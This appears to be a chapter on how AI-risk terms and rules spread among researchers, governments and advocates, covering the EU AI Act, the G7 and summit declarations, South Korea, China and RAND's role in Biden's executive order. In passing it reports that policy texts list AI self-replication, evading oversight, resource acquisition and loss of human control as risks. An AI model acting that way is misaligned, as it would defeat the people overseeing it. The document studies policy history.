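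Independent experts who chaired the working groups on risk wrote the chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the May 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks; Markus Anderljung, a main contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*; and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first frontier AI researcher in the British department that housed the taskforce. The chairs also included people from outside AI safety research, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

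Bengio and Anderljung fit the description of carriers well, because they had published their views long before they had any part in EU rules. But they did not bring loss of control into EU law, since the recital already mentioned it when they began. The Code changed the selection of risks. The four that every signatory must assess leave out bias, privacy and illegal content, which tie the recital to platform law, and include disinformation only as far as it counts as manipulation. These four look closer to the May 2023 list of dangerous capabilities than to the Digital Services Act. The Code's drafters were not solely responsible for this, because companies, governments and campaigners commented on successive drafts.

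### Another meaning of the term

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific evidence review that Bengio chaired, used "systemic risks" differently. Its January 2025 edition divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last category covered effects on labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration in a few companies, and harm to the environment, privacy and copyright.

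None of the four risks that the Code singles out is among the report's systemic risks. The report put weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Privacy and the environment, however, are among both the report's systemic risks and the Code's further examples. The report's systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across an economy, and many of them would exist even if every model did exactly what its users wanted. One is close to the original meaning of "systemic risk" in finance. If many banks and hospitals depend on a few models, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once.

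Bengio helped to produce two documents in the same year that used "systemic risk" for largely different harms. He is unlikely to have changed his mind, since the Code had to use the term that legislators had chosen, while the report could categorize risks freely. A word search would count both documents as using the same concept, and someone who read the report first might expect the Code to contain rules about unemployment.

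### What came from where

The Digital Services Act is the most likely source of the term and much of the legal design. Kutterer notes that both it and the AI Act place general duties on all providers and heavier ones on a small group, which must assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act also presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the corresponding AI duties if the platform complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks appear. This suggests that lawmakers saw the two kinds of risk as related. The provider's right to contest its classification came from elsewhere, and Kutterer compares it to a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

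The debate over frontier AI supplied the test for which models count as posing systemic risk, as well as the risks of weapons, self-replication and loss of control listed in the recital. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) treats "with systemic risk" as the Act's name for frontier AI. That is accurate for the models covered by default, but it leaves out the recital's concern with discrimination and privacy, and the Commission's power to designate a model because of its reach.

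Finance contributed less to the EU's concept of "systemic risk" than the term suggests. The idea of harm spreading through connected parts survives in the Act's phrase about the value chain and in the recital's mention of a chain reaction. But the Act has no counterpart to the financial criterion of substitutability, and no rule for many small models that might fail together.

Lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but not the classification rule. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to it. The Commission's published answers to common questions describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact", which is looser than the definition in Article 3. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the latter for very large platforms.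 Counterfeit toys can be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, while the AI Act's code of practice singles out weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

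## Do governments take the terms from research or from one another?

The AI Act's recital on systemic risk credits many of its examples to "international approaches". One of these was the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, released on 30 October 2023. Its list of risks includes models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The recital has the same items in nearly the same words. "Domain activity" is such odd English that two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. Both texts also refer to weapons "design acquisition", apparently missing a comma between the two words.

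EU lawmakers could therefore have mentioned self-replicating models in the recital without reading any research on them. Similarly, a term in any new national document may come from another government, which may or may not have got it from researchers.

### Four ways for a policy to spread

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied it in the 675 largest American cities, using rules on smoking in restaurants and government buildings and on young people's access to tobacco. They distinguished four mechanisms:

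- **Learning:** officials see that a policy has worked elsewhere and adopt it.
- **Competition:** officials consider what a policy will do to their economy, given their neighbours' policies. A city may fear that smokers will go to restaurants in the next town.
- **Imitation:** officials copy a government because they want to resemble it, whatever the policy's effects.
- **Coercion, or pressure:** a more powerful government uses law, money or trade to get its way.

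Each should leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Evidence sought in the smoking study | Comparable evidence for an AI term or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | More adoption where similar rules already covered more of the state's population, with a lasting effect | Adoption after results are available, and changes to whatever failed |
| Competition | Less adoption where customers could easily go to a neighbouring city without the rule | Rules no stricter than a rival's, or matching definitions that make trade easier |
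| Imitation | Adoption soon after the nearest bigger city, with an effect that fades | Quick copying from a prominent government, with little discussion of results |
| Pressure | Fewer city laws once the state had its own, above all if it barred local ones | Adoption after a statute, treaty or trade condition requires it |

Shipan and Volden examined the years from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence for all four mechanisms. Imitation was short-lived, and larger cities were better at learning from others and less likely to imitate. The evidence for learning is indirect, because Shipan and Volden could not measure how well each city's rules had worked. They instead measured cities' opportunity to learn, which also counts nearby rivals and big cities worth imitating. Testing all four mechanisms together helps to separate them, but Shipan and Volden accept that the mechanisms overlap in practice.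 For example, when a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, it provides a lesson, changes where people eat and sets an example.

AI terms differ from smoking rules in two ways. A government can adopt a new term with almost no money or effort, which makes imitation easier. And in 2023 no government had results from regulating frontier AI, so nobody could learn whether such rules worked. Officials could still learn how another government had worded a definition or got it through a legislature. That information is available immediately, so quick copying doesn't rule out this limited kind of learning.

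Governments may also adopt a term at about the same time because they have read the same research. This would look like diffusion between governments to someone who compared only the dates.

### From the White House to Brussels

The Hiroshima code calls the most capable models "advanced AI systems", never uses the word "frontier", and sets no compute threshold. It does ask developers to test for weapons risks and offensive cyber capabilities, share information about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", and reduce "systemic risks", a term it leaves undefined.

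Much of the G7 code came from an earlier text. Inflection AI, an American developer, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on commitments that it and six other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments already included testing whether models could "self-replicate", which researchers had tested in GPT-4 and Claude a few months before. The concept therefore most likely passed from researchers to companies and the White House, then to the G7, and finally to the EU.

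The EU takes part in G7 meetings, so in the last step its officials may have reused wording they had helped to write rather than simply copied the code. G7 ministers endorsed a wider package that included the code on 1 December 2023 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The EU's negotiators were short of time and had an agreed list available when they reached their deal a week later.

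Pressure is an unlikely explanation, since the code is voluntary and explicitly lets each jurisdiction take its own approach. The negotiators may have wanted companies to face consistent demands across countries, which would be a benign form of competition, but the shared wording can't show whether they did.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The recital also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the November summit.

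The declaration's definition of frontier AI closely follows the one British officials published five weeks earlier, including the comparison with "today's most advanced models". The declaration adds narrow systems that could cause harm. China, India and Brazil accepted this wording, though none had to use it at home. The declaration refers to "potentially harmful capabilities" instead of dangerous ones and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not contain a compute threshold or the term "systemic risk".

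The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, adopted more of the researchers' vocabulary. Its three main texts appear together in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed two of them, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the third. None of the texts that mention frontier AI define it.

The ministers' statement replaces "catastrophic" with "severe". It recommends considering a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, and it warns of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a phrase from the research team now called METR. The British government had used that phrase in its discussion paper before Bletchley, and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea, so British officials may well have supplied it. The phrase is so specialised that it very likely originated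 in research, but its use in the statement does not show that ministers from Chile or Kenya had read that research.

"Threshold" is a more misleading match, because the documents use the word for two different concepts. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. AI companies made a similar promise in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, as reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, commits them in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. These thresholds are levels of risk, while those in Biden's order and the AI Act are amounts of computation.

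### Paris and New Delhi

By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis had moved away from severe risks. Three days beforehand, EU delegations received a copy of the joint text, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025). According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

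The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "frontier" or "safety". It discusses security, access to computing and economic growth, and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, China and South Korea.

| Text | Name for the most capable AI | Language about severe risks | Thresholds |
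|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "Advanced AI systems" | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, "systemic risks" | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Frontier" AI, with a definition | "Potentially harmful capabilities", loss of control | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | "Frontier AI", undefined | "Severe risks", including weapons and evading oversight | Levels of risk, to be identified later |
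| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | "Potential security aspects" | None |

"Frontier" still appeared in the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". But the first commitment is about gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Here "frontier" mainly identifies the kind of company taking part.

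Britain and the United States endorsed a declaration that did not use the term "frontier AI" while a British government institute and several American states were still using it. The term's absence does not show that 90 governments had given up the concept, because a summit text has to suit everyone who signs it and the host strongly influences its subject.

### One report for thirty governments

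Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it is made. Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations. They spent many months collecting and summarising evidence, with support from administrative staff.

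The experts are allowed to use work that has not been peer reviewed. They choose sources for their originality and impact, and for how openly the authors discuss their methods, their limitations and opposing views. Much AI safety research first appears in company reports and blog posts. A government that would never cite a blog post directly can therefore do so indirectly, by citing an international report that relies on one.

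At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies". The report thus gives many governments the same vocabulary at once, which makes it harder to tell who copied whom. If two countries' documents describe loss of control in similar terms, one may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used the report.

Documents that draw on a common source can still use the same term differently, however. The report uses "systemic risks" for largely different harms from those the EU's code of practice singles out. The report's original title also used the G7's term, "advanced AI", when the governments receiving it were writing about "frontier AI".

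Bommasani considers the report the best available summary of evidence for AI policy, but points out that summarising evidence is different from forming a consensus. The UN's climate panel has a procedure for consensus, in which its authors meet repeatedly to work through disagreements, use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and record alternative views. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try something similar. Until someone does, a government can take a term from the report without knowing how many researchers accept the claim behind it.

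### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to identify and reduce risks from systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by presidential decree.

South Korea agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts and hosted the second summit. Neither text includes a compute threshold, so Korean drafters must have got theirs another way. By 2025 they had little need to work one out independently, because they had two obvious models, the EU's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ used in Biden's executive order and then in US state bills.

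South Korea may have chosen the American figure in imitation of the United States, but competition explains the choice at least as well. South Korea wants its own AI industry, and a threshold of 10²⁶ affects fewer of its developers than 10²⁵ would. Drafts or minutes could help distinguish these explanations if they showed whether officials considered 10²⁵ and, if so, why they rejected it. Research may still have had an indirect influence, because *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested 10²⁶ as an example.

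### China and the problem of translation

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI regulation was "now government policy in the USA, China, the EU and the UK". For China, "frontier AI regulation" is Belfield's description of the country's rules on generative AI. Those rules cover services offered to the public, whether or not the model is among the most capable, and deal largely with content and data.

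Belfield also reported that a draft Chinese AI law had adopted closer scrutiny for models trained with more compute. Legal scholars wrote the best-known drafts at the time, so a provision in one of them would show that Chinese academics knew the idea, but it would be much weaker evidence of the government's view.

Translation makes official texts harder to compare. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the difference between Bletchley's "safety" and New Delhi's "security" can disappear in Chinese. Belfield wrote that China had committed itself to creating an AI safety institute in a Communist Party document from July 2024. The document calls for a *zhidu* for supervising AI *anquan*. *Zhidu* usually means a system of rules, which need not involve a new organisation.

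China's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

The concern with control predates both versions. In 2019 a Chinese government expert committee called for AI to be *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials had also used for technology that did not depend on foreign suppliers. The word "control" is therefore poor evidence that the concern came from abroad or from research. The combination of acquiring resources and self-replication is much better evidence, because it closely resembles METR's definition of autonomous replication.

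This combination may not have come from another government. China is not in the G7 and did not agree to the Seoul ministers' statement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI that included autonomous replication and seeking power. Chinese officials could therefore have learned about the research directly from their own country's scientists, but the meeting alone doesn't show that the framework's drafters did so.

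The 2024 framework also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a threshold, but gave no number. The Chinese term for computing power, *suanli*, often means the capacity of hardware. Because the framework gave no unit, it is unclear whether the drafters meant hardware capacity or the total computation used in training, as American and EU lawmakers did.

### Ten governments, one text

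A count of governments that use a term may include duplicates, because several may have taken it from the same source. Francis Galton, a statistician, raised this problem in 1888 when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton asked how many of the societies had inherited or borrowed their customs from the same source, since those would not be separate cases.

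Suppose a government is twice as likely to adopt a term when its officials find the research persuasive, and an observer starts out 50% confident that officials generally find it persuasive. If ten governments adopt the term independently, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the observer's confidence rises to 99.9%. If one government adopts it and the other nine copy its text without considering the research, the odds double only once, to 2 to 1, and the observer's confidence rises to 67%.

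Most real cases fall in between. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of governments and *r* is the average correlation between their decisions. With ten governments and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.8. If the correlation is 0.9, it is about 1.1.

The Bletchley Declaration had 29 original participants, but its definition of frontier AI came mostly from one of them. The AI Act applies in 27 countries, but they share one list of systemic risks, which borrows from two other texts. The Korean threshold is probably not independent of the American ones.

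Signing is still some evidence of a government's views, because governments can refuse, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, when it could easily have stayed out. But a government signs or rejects a whole text, so its signature shows little about its view of any one term. Changes to a borrowed text are better evidence, because someone had to decide to make them. The EU's choice of 10²⁵ shows more about what its negotiators thought about compute than repeating 10²⁶ would have.

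## How can adopting an idea be told apart from the advocacy behind it?

Officials can sincerely believe in a rule because a campaign persuaded them, so their sincerity does not show that lobbying was irrelevant. Nor does proof that lobbyists were active show that officials lacked views of their own. Explaining a policy therefore requires establishing both whether the idea affected the decision and whether officials held it because of advocacy, meaning a deliberate effort to get a government to adopt the idea. Most of the tests that Jacobs proposed address only whether the idea mattered.

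### Four combinations

Advocacy can also produce a decision without changing anyone's mind, so the table asks whether it made a difference at all.

| | Advocacy made a difference | Advocacy made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The idea affected the decision** | Advocates persuade officials, who act on the idea | Officials find the idea in published work and act on it |
| **The idea did not affect the decision** | Pressure wins a decision whose reasoning officials do not share | Officials use the term only as a label |

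In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could eventually let a lone attacker cause a pandemic. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. It would have been persuasion if the testimony had led him to support a rule.

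Officials can also adopt an idea from research without anyone urging them to. For example, an official who has to define a large AI model might look up published estimates of training compute and decide that compute is a good measure.

Pressure is easier to suspect than to prove, because knowing who lobbied a politician does not show whether he was pressured or persuaded. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played key roles in lobbying the president not to sign the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* described Trump as caught between AI companies that wanted few rules and a public increasingly hostile to AI. He was pressured if he held back to keep the companies' support, but persuaded if Sacks and Zuckerberg convinced him that the order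 would harm the country.

The word "frontier" in the New Delhi commitments is closer to a pure label. Advocates may also convince officials of an idea without affecting their decision, because the officials would have made the same decision for other reasons.

### Rival explanations

Five explanations come up repeatedly in accounts of AI policy in 2023. Each predicts somewhat different evidence.

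| Explanation | Timing | People | Private records | Content of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by advocates | Officials' views change after they meet advocates | Officials with no earlier record of the view | Advocates' memos, then officials repeating the reasoning | Distinctive details from the advocates' proposals |
| Carriers already in office | Officials hold the view before advocates approach them | Known supporters of the idea in the posts that draft the rule | Officials asking for help with goals they have already set | Much the same details, whoever supplied the wording |
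| Strategic use | The decision or its deadline comes first and the idea later | Political and press staff in the lead | Talk of credit, rivals and headlines | Prominent language and few costly duties |
| Company interests | Action follows company lobbying | Company staff and lobbyists | Companies' requests and officials' concessions | Weak duties, or duties that leading companies already meet |
| A shared shock, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4 | Many governments act within months | Officials with no link to the advocates reach similar views | References to the new models | General concern, with details that vary between governments |

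Several of these explanations can be true at once. A shock might explain why a government wanted a rule in 2023, and advocacy might explain which rule it chose. Persuasion and carriers are especially hard to separate because both would produce nearly the same text. Finding an advocate's proposal in a law makes both more likely but does little to decide between them.

### RAND's part in Biden's order

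The reporting rules in Section 4 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, make a good test case because an outside organisation helped draft them. Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

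Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. According to Senator Ted Cruz's summary of the report in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND, presumably Alstott, and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a RAND spokesperson who described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions and said RAND exists to research important topics and share that research. Cruz wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged the organisation's help days before Biden signed the order, while a spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. These statements can all be true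 if Matheny's colleagues did the work and their recommendations included draft text. Cruz, who portrayed the order as a plan to control speech, had reason to play up RAND's role and RAND had reason to play it down, but by both accounts RAND supplied material.

Critics were mainly concerned about who was funding RAND. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend all $26 million at his discretion. Published totals differ because they leave out different gifts. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* gives a total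 of more than $15 million, which matches the April and May gifts, while Cruz's $16 million matches those from April and October.

The funder also had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of the trust that oversees it. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. Moskovitz said that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy.

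Alstott was circulating a plan for AI licences well before the order. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not final. Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND that year came the same month, so Alstott had probably begun the proposal before RAND had the money.

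### Checking the six recommendations

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official, Alstott, had made to Congress. They appear in his Senate testimony of 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Two of them concern gene synthesis, the manufacture of custom DNA. The table compares all six with the order's text in the Federal Register (2023).

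| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Owners had to report clusters. The Commerce Department was to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. There was no security duty for clusters | Partial |
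| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations should have to protect them from theft and leaks | Developers had to report their protections, with the same interim threshold | Reporting only |
| Independent assessors should review these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers had to report red-team results. The reporting rules required no independent review and gave no power to stop a release | Weak |
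| Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Section 4 created none. A separate programme was to track clinical errors caused by AI in health care | No general equivalent |
| Gene-synthesis companies and device makers should have to check their customers | Officials were to write screening standards, and agencies were to make researchers they funded buy from suppliers that followed them | Through funding conditions |
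| Suppliers should have to screen synthetic DNA longer than a threshold, such as 50 base pairs | The same standards covered screening of sequences, with no length given | Through funding conditions |

Cruz was roughly right about the subjects, since five of the six appear in Section 4 in some form. But he was wrong if he meant that the government did what Alstott recommended. The government mostly replaced requirements to do something with requirements to report on it, and dropped the most intrusive proposal, which would have let officials stop a model's release.

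Even the closest match, the duty to report clusters, was looser than Alstott's version. The order's interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ per second at the precision then common in training, so an owner would have needed roughly 100,000 of them before having to report, ten times Alstott's figure of 10,000.

The reporting rules also contain things that Alstott did not recommend. Developers had to report tests for "self-replication or propagation", which the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does not mention. This item more likely came from the companies' July commitments to the White House, which already included it, than from RAND. Alstott's testimony also did not mention the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duties without a new law. RAND's unpublished drafts may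 have suggested using the Act, but any government lawyer could have suggested it too.

Alstott proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ in his Senate testimony six weeks before the order, whereas the revision of *Frontier AI Regulation* that suggests this number came out after it. This does not show that the White House got the number from him. When he testified in mid-September, officials had probably been working on the order for some time, and he had recently been their colleague, so he may have recommended what he already knew they would accept.

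### Which explanations survive

Companies had legal duties that depended on the order's definitions, so the order did more than adopt a label. The idea clearly came from outside the White House, and RAND's drafts provided a route in. But it is much harder to establish whether RAND changed officials' minds or helped people who already agreed.

There is good evidence that people carried these ideas into government. Alstott had worked on technology risks at the White House science office and on the National Security Council. Matheny held senior posts in both and left in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records, released under the Freedom of Information Act, showing that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan came from the Center for Security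 and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded with money from Open Philanthropy. So people who took AI risks seriously were working in the White House long before RAND sent any drafts.

The same records weaken the claim that a donor was paying for White House staff. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The records concern hiring and contain no information about what RAND wrote for the order.

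Carriers alone cannot explain the timing, because Matheny spent more than a year in the White House without producing a reporting rule like this one. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious reason a rule became possible in 2023. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, describes him as worried in spring 2023 that the public was not alarmed enough. Reed, whom Biden had put in charge of AI strategy, invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues to the White House, so RAND was not the only source of advice. Reed also seems to have been looking for experts who shared his concern.

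The idea predated the shock, though. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told senators on 8 March, six days before GPT-4 came out, that AI was advancing faster than government policy. In April he warned lawmakers that large models could help develop cyber and biological weapons (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023). He had founded a research centre on such questions in 2019. New models made the warnings more credible and gave officials a reason to listen.

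Strategic use could explain the order's date, since Biden signed it two days before Britain's AI summit and would have wanted something to show there. It explains the contents less well, because he did not need rules on how federally funded biologists buy DNA to get a headline. But the reporting duties required little of companies at first, so they are weak evidence of conviction.

The remaining explanation is that the new models created demand for a policy, officials with relevant views were receptive, and RAND supplied some of the content. Private records could show how much persuasion took place. An early White House email asking RAND to help with a reporting rule would support the carrier explanation. Notes showing that an official went from opposing the rule to supporting it after reading a RAND memo would support persuasion.

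Several people have tried to obtain such records. In *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued over Commerce Department documents, including any that mentioned AI together with the Defense Production Act or the White House. Cruz asked RAND for everything it had given the government since January 2021. He also asked for a list of its meetings with federal employees from June to November 2023, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship*. The list would help establish the order of events, but only the drafts could show what RAND contributed.

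### Did the companies want it?

Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic and OpenAI led some critics to suspect that the safety argument was a cover for commercial interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those companies and spare smaller competitors. Raji's argument about licensing is plausible, but the order did not require licences.

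The companies also disagreed about licences. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require them, while Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Jacobs suggests testing sincerity by checking whether people take the same position when they have nothing to gain. Critics linked Matheny and Alstott to Anthropic, but both recommended licensing, which Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly criticised. This is evidence against the charge that they were simply promoting Anthropic's wishes, though Anthropic might still have benefited from licensing.

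In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a policy that companies lobbied for is not capture unless it also harms the public interest. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank employees, to ask which channels of influence mattered most.

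| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. They were more afraid of weak rules than of strict ones that keep out competitors, and only three interviews dealt with how AI policy affects competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out rivals.

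One interviewee described a subtler motive that fits Biden's order better. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs and competitors have to match them. The leading developers had promised in July 2023 to test their models, and in October the order required them to report test results. Company interests may therefore explain why the order required so little beyond reporting, but they don't explain why officials worried about frontier models at all.

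The interview counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The questions were about companies, so the findings provide little evidence about influence from think tanks or charitable funders. Wei was a fellow at one such think tank, RAND, whose ethics committee approved the study. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much harsher view of the industry in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises their evidence, which includes lobbying, political donations, and former policymakers taking jobs with AI companies.

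### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in public offices and think tanks. By October 2023 the three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow directly from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the proposal.

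Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, called the influence covert. That is too strong for the placements, which Horizon listed on its website, though a senator's constituents were unlikely to know to look there.

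A better test would compare how senators' positions changed after a fellow arrived with how the positions of similar senators without a fellow changed over the same period. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because offices already interested in AI are the most likely to want an AI specialist.

Outside funding of government staff is not limited to people worried about catastrophic risk. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. In another letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz complained that such arrangements let agencies obtain talent "at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that governments should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly to avoid being "overpowered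 by corporate lobbying". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the related point that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Senators would therefore not necessarily have received neutral advice without the fellows.

### When officials shape what advocates offer

Advocates adapt their language to the officials they want to convince, so influence also runs in the opposite direction from the one the accounts above mostly describe. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post written partly for people trying to improve government policy on AI risk, is unusually open about this. It recommends terms that describe the intended systems well and do not have "unnecessarily negative connotations" for the audience. "Superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people, and "transformative AI"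 is jargon. "Frontier", by contrast, seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who knew the word from Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a proposed Endless Frontier Act.

The post also lists drawbacks of the term "frontier". One person associated it with American colonialism, and using the industry's preferred term might make a speaker seem sympathetic to industry. Models behind the frontier could also be dangerous, so the term might draw attention away from some of the risk.

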